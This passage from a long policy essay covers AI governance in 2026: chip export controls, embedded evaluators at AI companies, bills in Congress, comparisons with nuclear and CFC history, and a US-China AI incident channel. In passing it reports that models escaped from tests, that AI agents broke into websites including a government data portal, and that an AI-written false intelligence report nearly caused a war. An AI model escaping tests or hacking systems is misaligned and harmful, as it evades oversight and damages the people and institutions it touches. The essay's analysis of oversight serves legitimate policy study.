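Meanwhile, Chinese companies found that they could rent computing time on American AI chips they could not buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips, as data centers there sold computing time to companies in China. The 2023 rule barred exporting advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but did not expressly address selling the chips' computing time.

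BIS closed much of this gap on November 19, 2026. Exporters now need a license if they know that a foreign data center will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or some 20 other places, most of them under American arms embargoes. The rule measures this in total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP of a chip = 2 × multiply-and-add operations per second (in trillions) × length of each number in bits

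An Nvidia H100 can do about 495 trillion such operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The limit for a data center, or a group of linked ones, is a total TPP of 12 million, which 758 H100s or 223 of the newer B300 chips would exceed.

A chip seller must also collect evidence of how a data center screens its own customers. If the data center refuses to provide it, the government will presume that the seller knew about any Chinese use, unless the seller can resolve the doubt. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule and requires licenses for advanced chips going to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, because buyers there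 might divert them.

The rule may face legal trouble. BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity was not subject to its export regulations, and had supported a bill in Congress to give it power over such sales. It now maintains that some of this business has been illegal since 2023. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes the reversal and points to signs of a split within the government. BIS's announcement (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The rule also covers only exports, so by its own terms it does not stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips in a data center in the United States.

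### Do the chip controls work?

Chinese firms have found ways around the controls. Besides the rentals, Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* reports claims of black-market sales and the recent discovery of Nvidia B300 chips in a data center that China Telecom used.

China's AI companies have also stayed close to the frontier. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available American models. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a wider gap on hacking tasks. These gaps are small, four years after BIS issued a rule meant to keep the American lead as large as possible. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary at the time, later called trying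 to hold China back "a fool's errand" and described the controls as "speed bumps", according to *Inside the Biden Administration’s Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future*.

A shortage of chips could still make a difference despite the small gap, because Chinese companies were still using the restricted chips abroad. Their own statements suggest that the shortage hurts. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, said the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem than money. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times (November 2026), *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Such a company has some reason to exaggerate, since it wants customers and officials to help maintain its supply of chips.

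The controls also give China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry, which could make them less useful over time. Nobody can observe how far Chinese AI would have come without the controls, but they have probably raised costs and slowed Chinese developers somewhat, while falling well short of the 2022 rule's goals. The November rule is a better test than anything so far. If officials enforce it, Moonshot's forecast is specific enough to check within about a year.

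### Evaluators inside the companies

In 2020 *Mechanisms for Supporting Verifiable Claims*, which Sam Clarke later gave as an example of tactics research, recommended that outsiders audit AI developers. On its 2023 page, METR also called for third parties to have opportunities to critique a company's policy, and it expected later regulation to include audits. By then METR had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release. Evaluators in this period usually had brief, limited access to a nearly finished model, so they learned little about how the company worked.

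On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the resident examiners that US regulators place inside large banks. It cannot veto what METR publishes but can require narrow redactions.

METR published its first major findings three weeks later, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It also found that a risk report Anthropic published in August understated the acceleration. An outside tester with access only to a finished model would have had great difficulty learning this.

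In the same assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason, but the arrangement leaves readers to take METR's word for how strong its case is.

Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had reached its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic attributed this to its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not to what it had observed in current ones. The public record does not show what part METR played in the disclosure.

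In mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations that study AI systems, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, to work as embedded assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

METR's staff are only partly comparable to bank examiners. Bank examiners work for a government agency that has a legal right to the bank's records and can order the bank to change, and they keep most of what they find confidential. METR's staff work inside a company at its invitation. They can't order changes, but they can tell the public what they find. A company that ended the arrangement after a damaging report would be embarrassed but would break no law. METR's position is also unusual because it now examines companies that adopted the kind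 of policy it invented, and it works inside two competitors at once.

METR's role in both the 2023 proposal and the 2026 practice is unusually direct evidence of continuity between them. It is less clear why the companies agreed when they did. Their models had escaped from tests that summer, their chief executives were publicly discussing a slower pace of development, and legislators were drafting bills to send in government evaluators. Any of these could have mattered more than METR's earlier arguments.

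Governments have also begun to support outside evaluation. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes two laws that Newsom signed in September 2026. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors with standards for their independence. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that the state could not expect the industry "to simply grade its own homework". Embedding evaluators has reached the implementation stage as a policy of two companies, but as a legal requirement it is still in policy development.

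### Expert assessment

Governments at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, agreed to support a shared review of the science. This became the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit. The first full report, written with about 100 experts, was published in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. About 30 governments nominated experts to advise on it. The report summarizes the evidence on what AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them, but does not recommend policies.

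It has not led to any rule in the way the technology panel's findings led to tighter limits on CFCs. Its influence is easier to see in the words officials and researchers use. The 2025 report described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may adopt bad policies if they act early and may be too late if they wait. Ziosi and colleagues use the same term to explain the purpose of SB 53, which is to make companies produce evidence that can guide later laws. This resembles the slow spread of ideas that Carol Weiss found among mental health officials, although a shared phrase does not prove that anyone decided differently.

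The United Nations General Assembly created a separate body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. It appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, over the objection of the United States. The panel's annual reports are meant to inform a dialogue among governments. Its mandate also rules out telling governments what to do.

Both efforts are operating, so governments have adopted and implemented the idea of an expert assessment. Neither is attached to a treaty or a regulator that has to respond to the findings. The EU comes closer to this with its scientific panel of 60 experts. Virkkunen said the Commission uses the panel's recommendations in enforcing the AI Act.

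### Three proposals in Congress

The most far-reaching American proposals have advanced the least. By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major plans to regulate frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

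| Proposal | Main sponsor | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable for harm their models do to third parties through unintended actions, and lets the government require limits on how fast abilities grow |

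The bills adopt ideas that had already made some progress elsewhere. The SAFE AI Act would turn the companies' voluntary arrangement with evaluators into something much closer to bank supervision. The power to block a model would restore the part of METR's proposal that California left out, and the government rather than the company would decide when to stop. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months, and METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic suggests that models could change a great deal in that time.

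It is hard to show that the earlier policies led to these federal proposals. The proposals' sponsors could draw on the state laws and the companies' own frameworks, but the incidents of 2026 gave them a separate reason to act. Newsom asked Washington for national rules when he signed the audit laws. The federal proposals address the same concern, but his request may not have prompted them.

The three proposals are at the stages of policy development and advocacy, and the political conditions are poor. President Trump firmly opposes regulating the industry, The New Indian Express reports. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues found that the lobbying campaigns they followed rarely won anything against an administration that defended the existing policy, although most of these campaigns concerned issues much less prominent than AI. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027,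 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

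## How far AI resembles the earlier cases

Several people in the older cases reasoned by analogy. Farhana Yamin took the idea of a zero target for greenhouse gases from the phase-out of CFCs, and governments adopted it. Campaigners for the 2009 American climate bill tried to repeat the acid rain law of 1990, and lost. People who propose AI policies also use analogies, as when Anthropic compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners. An analogy provides some evidence, but its strength depends on what AI has in common with the older case.

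### When a lesson carries over

A lesson from history is usually a claim that one thing led to another. It applies to AI if whatever made the first lead to the second is also present in AI and nothing new prevents the same result. Other resemblances, even striking ones, are irrelevant.

Edward Parson thought companies sent good engineers to the Montreal Protocol's technology panel because a 50% cut in CFCs was already coming and they needed replacements. If he was right, a similar panel on AI safeguards would get candid help only from companies that expected a binding limit. Copying the panel's membership rules without such a limit would not be enough.

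A lesson can also fit only part of a technology. The lock on a warhead works because it sits inside a protected shell, where the person holding the weapon can't reach it. A company that runs a model on its own servers has a similar advantage, since it can refuse a request or cut off a customer. Once people can download the model's weights, they can retrain it to remove its safeguards, so a lock of this kind protects very little.

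An analogy can fail at several points. Suppose, with invented numbers, that historians have a 70% chance of being right about what caused the old result. Suppose there is then a 60% chance that AI shares the cause, and a 70% chance that nothing new interferes:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 0.29

The lesson then has a 29% chance of holding for the reason given, although each step looked more likely than not. The policy might still work for some other reason. Several earlier cases that support the same lesson would raise the odds, as long as they are different cases and not just different articles about one case.

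### Forty-three works on nuclear history

Scholars writing about the catastrophic risks of AI have drawn on nuclear history more than on any other precedent. Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases, a preprint server and the web and found 43 English-language works that use the nuclear case to make recommendations for AI. Hatz grouped them by the problem they address.

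Some studies look at the first years of the atomic age. Before anyone had a bomb, the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to persuade colleagues to keep their fission research secret, and one study found that his effort had at best limited or ambiguous success. In another, the philosopher Toby Ord examined how Soviet spies got around security at Los Alamos. He concluded that rivals would stay close behind any leading AI project, so a team that put off safety research until the last moment would have little time for it. In December 2026, the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best American models. This fits Ord's conclusion, but spying may not be the reason, since AI developers also learn from one another's publications and products.

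A larger group of papers deals with rivalry between states. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. In their version, each power would refrain from seeking dominance through superintelligence because the other could sabotage its AI infrastructure. Stafford and colleagues combined models of a nuclear arms race and a patent race. They found that spending on safety can increase the danger by encouraging competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner, and that races between closely matched competitors are especially dangerous.

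The works on international institutions mostly discuss whether AI needs its own version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and most stress why a copy would not work. The IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules. Software is harder to inspect than uranium because it is spread widely and changes quickly. Private companies lead AI development, and governments do not agree about its risks the way they agreed about the risks of the bomb after Hiroshima.

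The last group of papers, on safety regulation within one country, is the most optimistic. These papers cover how governments regulate nuclear power stations and other risky industries, such as aviation, medicines and finance. They suggest borrowing the nuclear power rule that an operator must show in advance that its risks are below a set level. They also suggest reporting systems for accidents and near misses, and liability laws that make the operator responsible and require it to carry insurance. Their optimism seems justified, because these lessons depend on a regulator with legal power over a known operator, which one government can create by passing a law.

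Hatz's main finding is that most of these uses of the nuclear comparison do not require AI to be much like nuclear weapons. Nuclear history supplies both concepts, such as deterrence, and warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan. It also makes radical proposals easier to discuss, since serious people once proposed giving an international body a monopoly on the bomb. On this view, the many differences that critics point out can be useful, because they can show that a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI.

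This supports the analogy as a source of ideas more than as evidence. If someone learns that an IAEA for AI would fail because software is hard to inspect, the evidence comes from facts about software, and the comparison with the IAEA only raised the question. The review's selection rules also favor its conclusion. Hatz left out works that discuss the analogy without recommending anything for AI, and a writer who thinks the comparison is useless has less reason to draw recommendations from it. The 43 works provide far fewer than 43 independent observations, because many discuss the same few episodes between 1939 and 1968.

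Hatz also noticed that the episode writers most often compare with AI has been changing. Early works focused on the 1940s, when scientists feared a weapon that did not yet exist. Later works focused on inspections, treaties and the regulation of power stations. Hatz thinks the most relevant comparison may be shifting faster than researchers can study it.

### Nuclear power, the internet, encryption and genes

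Comparing several technologies makes it harder to pick only the one that supports a preferred conclusion. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND report, compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering because influential people were already proposing to copy how governments had handled each one. For example, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had suggested a body like the IAEA, while others wanted AI to have the openness of the early internet.

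Vermeer compared the four earlier technologies on whether they pose security or safety risks, whether they have both civilian and military uses, how hard it is to enter the field, and whether there is something physical to control. Nuclear technology poses such risks, has both kinds of use, is hard to enter, and involves physical materials that can be controlled. The internet seemed to pose no such risks when its designers built it. Encryption had risks and military uses, but a newcomer could develop it cheaply and there was nothing physical to control.

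The ratings have no column for AI because Vermeer thinks the answers depend on how it develops. If AI is dangerous and expensive, and relies on equipment that governments can monitor, parts of the system for governing nuclear technology might suit it. If it poses little danger, private standards bodies like those for the internet might be enough. If it is dangerous and cheap, Vermeer warns against repeating the American attempt to control encryption. Export controls did not stop encryption software from spreading, and the constitutional protection of free speech cast doubt on the legal basis for restricting it. The policy also set national security against the interests of American companies.

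By late 2026 AI fits both the expensive scenario and the cheap one. Only a handful of companies can train a leading model, but some months later an open-weight model of similar ability appears, and many more people can run or alter it. Controls on chips may slow the training of leading models, but once a similar open-weight model has been released, governments face something close to the problem they had with encryption.

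The genetic engineering case is the most useful of the four for anyone who wants a pause in AI development. In the 1970s biologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, wrote safety guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in California, and then resumed the work. The Soviet delegates joined the consensus. There were few researchers, they agreed there was a risk, and they kept the discussion to technical safety.

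A later call not to alter the genes of human embryos failed. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies born from edited embryos. Other researchers had known about the work and not stopped it. By then more people had a stake in the outcome, more money was involved, and the disagreement was about ethics as well as safety. When scientists asked again for a worldwide moratorium, leading colleagues opposed it.

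AI resembles the second episode much more than the first. An open letter in 2023 asked laboratories to pause training their largest models, but Vermeer notes that even many signatories carried on. Vermeer thinks a pause is unlikely to succeed without agreement on the risk it is meant to address. One weakness in the comparison is that Vermeer classed genetic engineering as having no military use. Vermeer acknowledges that this rating describes policy in the 1970s, and synthetic DNA is now screened because people worry about such uses.

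### Six features

The earlier cases differ from AI, and from one another, in ways that affect which of their lessons apply. The entries below are rough judgments.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | CFCs | Carbon dioxide | Sulfur dioxide | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | Years | Decades | Decades | Decades | Months |
| Who holds the evidence | Governments, in secret | Public scientists on the harm, companies on substitutes | Public scientists | The regulator, from monitors in smokestacks | Mostly the companies |
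| Number of producers | Ten states so far | Five main companies | Nearly everyone | About 3,200 generating units | A few at the frontier, more within months |
| Substitutes | None that nuclear states accept | Ready for sprays, developed later for the rest | Good for electricity and cars, worse elsewhere | Cleaner coal and scrubbers | Few |
| Visibility of harm | Obvious after Hiroshima | Hidden until the ozone hole | Gradual | Damaged lakes visible, damaged lungs less so | Real incidents, no catastrophe |
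| Ease of verification | Moderate | Fairly easy | Fairly easy | Very easy | Hard for software, moderate for chips |

AI changes faster than the technologies in the earlier cases. The CFCs that governments banned in the 1990s were much the same chemicals that companies had sold since the 1930s, and coal plants run for decades. Nuclear weapons changed faster, but a principle that Kennedy accepted in 1962 was still not applied to the Minuteman until 1977. AI models change within months, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that progress is speeding up. Montreal's scheduled reviews therefore look worth copying, but at intervals shorter than four years. Even the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay is long. If downloadable models stay about three months behind the leading ones, they will pass the level that worried Congress well before the law's main measures begin.

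AI companies hold more of the relevant evidence than CFC makers did. University and government scientists could measure ozone without DuPont's help. They needed the companies only to find out how quickly industry could do without CFCs, and for ten years the companies' answer was discouraging. AI companies are the first to know what an unreleased model can do, and they also know what making it safer would cost. METR's staff have narrowed the gap between what Anthropic knows and what outsiders know, but they cannot publish everything they learn. The nearest older case is nuclear weapons, where secrecy misled even American war planners.

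An industry with few companies is easier to regulate, and frontier AI resembles the CFC industry in this respect. But anyone can download an open-weight model, whereas making CFCs required a chemical plant, so limits on the leading AI companies would address most of the danger only while the weights stay private. The nuclear record is a little encouraging. President Kennedy expected 15 to 25 countries to have the bomb by the 1970s, but Vermeer counts only ten that have ever acquired it, including South Africa, which gave it up. Control of materials that are hard to make probably had a lot to do with that, and the closest equivalent for AI is advanced chips.

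Chemists could replace the CFCs in refrigerators because chlorine, the harmful part, was not needed to absorb heat. In AI, the harmful and useful parts often can't be separated. A model that finds software flaws for a company to fix can find the same flaws for an attacker. Companies can reduce the risk by refusing dangerous requests or withholding some abilities from the public, but customers are paying for the general ability. The lesson from CFCs that regulation prompts the development of substitutes is therefore one of the riskiest to apply to AI. It would hold better for narrower things, such as safer training methods.

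*Visibility.* By 2026 AI had caused incidents that governments noticed. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents, programs that carry out tasks online by themselves, had broken into websites, including an Australian government data portal. But nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, and in 2024 Vermeer found that descriptions of one lacked the detail and rigor of the nuclear scenarios, in which a known number of warheads would do a calculable amount of damage. The ozone treaty shows that governments can act on a harm that nobody has seen. However, the ozone negotiators could point to a short chain of chemical reactions, while the arguments about losing control of AI are much longer and more disputed.

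*Verification.* The acid rain program was the easiest to police, because a monitor in each smokestack recorded the emissions. Outsiders can check a country's reported greenhouse gas emissions against measurements of the air, which is how scientists noticed that emissions of HFC-23 were higher than governments reported. They have no similar way to see what someone is training in a data center. Baker, whose work is in Hatz's review, argued that checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking a nuclear one if inspectors concentrated on chips and governments developed the methods in advance. Sastry and colleagues also favor controls on computing power, but they pointed out that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation, and that there is no nuclear equivalent of publishing a model's weights.

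AI resembles a different earlier case in nearly every row of the table, and no case matches its speed. Someone who already favors a policy can therefore usually find a row that supports it. It is more reliable to start with what caused the outcome in the earlier case. For example, if a lesson depends on there being few producers, the CFC case is relevant even if the two technologies differ in other ways.

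### When asking for evidence causes delay

Tobacco regulation shows the risk of letting companies control the evidence about their products. Tobacco companies used inconclusive studies to exaggerate the uncertainty about smoking. Fossil fuel companies similarly misled the public about climate change, although their own internal reports anticipated severe harm. In July 2025 a group of computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists argued in the journal *Science* that AI policy should rest on evidence, but that demands for evidence have sometimes been an excuse for inaction.

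Tobacco companies could delay regulation because they knew more than the public, profited from doubt and faced officials who thought they needed proof. AI companies also know more than the public, and many officials want proof. But AI companies profit from doubt less consistently, because the heads of several have warned loudly about their own products, and three of them signed the letter in favor of mandatory DNA screening. Deliberate deception therefore looks like less of a danger than it was with tobacco, but an honest company can still withhold evidence for commercial reasons and cause the same delay.

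The group proposed using policy to produce the evidence sooner. Three of its members had co-led the expert group whose advice shaped California's SB 53, and the proposals resemble that law in places. Governments would encourage companies to test models before release, with outside help, and the testers would publish who paid them and how much access and time they had. Large developers would tell the public, as well as regulators, how they manage risk. Reports of harm after release would be collected using an agreed definition of a reportable event. Researchers who break a company's terms of service to test its safeguards would have legal protection, as some security researchers already do, if they followed set rules.

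Governments could follow two further suggestions without settling the argument about AI. They could strengthen defenses that are already too weak, such as the security of ordinary software and suppliers' checks on orders for biological materials. They could also agree in advance how to respond if particular evidence appeared, as some governments do in fiscal and disaster policy. People who disagree about whether a danger will arise can still agree on what to do if it does. METR proposed a similar approach to companies in 2023.

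The group also recommended focusing on *marginal risk*, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. This is a sensible way to avoid blaming AI for old problems, but it could become another source of delay. Measuring marginal risk properly takes a controlled trial, and the models tested may be obsolete by the time it ends, so a legislature that waited for the results might end up regulating the previous generation of models.

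American ozone law let the EPA regulate a chemical without first proving that it caused harm. The nuclear safety rule that Hatz et al. want to borrow goes further and makes the operator prove that its plant is safe enough. SB 53 makes companies disclose what they know, but leaves later laws to decide whether regulators must prove harm or companies must prove safety.

### Arms control, climate policy and their sceptics

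Doubts about using nuclear treaties as a model for AI have grown since most of the works in Hatz's review appeared. An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026), an American defense publication, describes a political problem and a technological one. The political problem is that the great powers show little interest in a new treaty, even for weapons they understand well. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. The technological problem is that AI has both civilian and military uses, so cheating is hard to detect and governments are reluctant to disclose what they have. No government yet knows how large AI's military advantage will be, so each is reluctant to accept a limit that might cause it to lose its lead.

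The political objection would apply to any new arms treaty. The second objection is specific to AI, and it is the better argument against copying nuclear agreements. Those who still find something usable in these agreements tend to respond by narrowing the aim. Scharre and Lamberth, for example, would limit specific, well-defined military abilities that both sides want to avoid and that inspectors could check. Hickey studied the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and concluded that engineers should make permitted and forbidden AI systems easier to tell apart, because a later treaty would depend on it. Both proposals require a clear difference between what is permitted and what is forbidden, which made the old treaties checkable, and Hickey's tries to create that difference.

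The *International AI Safety Report* borrowed from the IPCC the idea of an independent review of the science by experts from many countries. But the IPCC's findings influenced the Paris Agreement partly because governments already had a climate treaty, with regular meetings where scientists briefed the delegates. Without such a process, an AI report can still inform people, as this one seems to have done, but there is no reason to expect it to change a rule in the way the IPCC helped to.

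### The US–China incident channel

A *confidence-building measure* is a modest alternative to a treaty, a voluntary and usually unenforceable step that helps rivals understand each other and avoid an accidental war. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, proposed such measures for military AI, including standards for notifying other countries about AI-enabled systems. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on something similar.

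The two governments held their first dialogue on AI that month as part of their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed at the White House to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Two months later they met again in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that they had agreed no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

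The Cold War record gives some reason for hope. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and Washington used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1972 the two countries signed an agreement to prevent dangerous incidents between their navies. In 1987 they agreed to open centers in the State Department and the Soviet defense ministry to exchange information, and in 2013 Washington and Moscow extended the centers' work to cyber incidents. In October 2016 Barack Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

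These measures depended on both sides wanting to avoid a war that neither had chosen, not on trust or friendship, and they did not limit anybody's weapons. The United States and China share that interest now, since neither government would gain from an accidental war. War on the Rocks reports that in the spring of 2026, during the American operation against Iran, a false intelligence report written by AI almost led to a war with China.

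The record also shows limits. Nobody can show what would have happened in 1967 or 1973 without the hotline. Voluntary measures are easy to abandon. In 2023, Russia announced that it would stop sharing the information about its armed forces that a European agreement called for. Negotiating can also become an end in itself.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, looked at what has kept American and Chinese officials talking in the past, including under a long-running agreement on military safety at sea. They concluded that such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and both sides get practical benefits.

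By those conditions, the new arrangement has started unevenly. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the governments planned a second dialogue for November 27, which suggests they want regular meetings, but it is unclear whether that dialogue took place. The subject is still broad, with the shared worries listed before the Shenzhen meeting ranging from hacking and biological weapons to runaway agents and mass surveillance. An investor quoted in The Straits Times pointed out that the text has to define an "incident" and specify who answers at each end.

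CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has sensibly suggested that officials begin with the misuse of AI by people who work for neither government, first in cyberattacks and biology. Neither side would have to reveal its military plans, and both would benefit.

The incident channel is vulnerable because it is tied to the trade talks. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the AI dialogue, also negotiate tariffs, whereas the Cold War centers belonged to a foreign ministry and a defense ministry. The United States tightened its rules on AI chips the week of the Shenzhen meeting, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected those curbs to test relations. If the trade talks break down, the two governments could lose the channel when they need it most.

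When the hotline was set up in 1963, a government knew if one of its own missiles had been launched. With AI, it may not know about an attack that came from its own country. An AI agent that breaks into a Chinese power company might belong to an American business, and officials in Washington might hear about it from Beijing. Before they could assure Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack, they would need the American business to tell them what happened. SB 53 requires developers to report serious incidents, but the reports go to California's emergency office and can take up to 15 days. Unless Washington gets its own faster reports, American officials may have to use the channel in a crisis without knowing what happened.

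The promise about human control is weaker than the channel. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the promise appears in no written statement from the talks ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it or which operations count as major. The promise follows a 2024 understanding between the two countries that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Like that understanding, it may still be useful as a shared expectation, because if one side openly departed from it, the other would have a warning.

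The hotline had its first serious use four years after it was set up, so the channel's lack of results by December 2026 is weak evidence about whether it works. A better early test is whether officials agree on a definition of an incident and rehearse a call before they need to make one.

### Does it take a disaster?

Some people think governments will accept real limits on AI only after a disaster. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on military AI, fatal mistakes would recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". Nuclear history gives this view some support. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other, and they expect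 no broad AI agreement until the major powers reach a similar understanding. Vermeer also thinks a call for a pause might get a different response after an incident that made the public starkly aware of the danger.

The earlier cases do not support a general rule that policy follows disaster. Hiroshima was the most shocking event in any of them, yet the plan for international control failed. Kennedy's order to lock warheads, the acid rain law, the vaccine commitment and the net zero goal all came without a sudden disaster, and governments had agreed to negotiate the ozone treaty before they knew about the ozone hole. Among the successes, only the Nunn–Lugar law closely followed an emergency, and it worked because people had spent years preparing.

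The view that policy change needs a disaster holds up better for agreements that require sacrifices from rival powers. The successes that came without a disaster are little evidence against it there, because one government could order the locks and the Paris Agreement required little of any country. An agreement in which the United States and China each gave up part of an AI lead would be closer to the Baruch Plan than to any of those successes.

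A disaster could also make agreement harder. The BP oil spill damaged the compromise behind the American climate bill. An AI incident that crossed the Pacific could look like an attack, and each government might respond by speeding up its military work. Vermeer adds that even after a frightening incident, a pause would probably need guidelines written by organizations that companies and researchers already trusted. Those organizations would have to be built before the incident.

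Liao also wants people to act now, by writing more concrete accounts of how an AI error could start a war or make one worse. He says there are still too few. This work needs few resources and no treaty, and it would give American and Chinese officials something specific to discuss when they try to define an incident.
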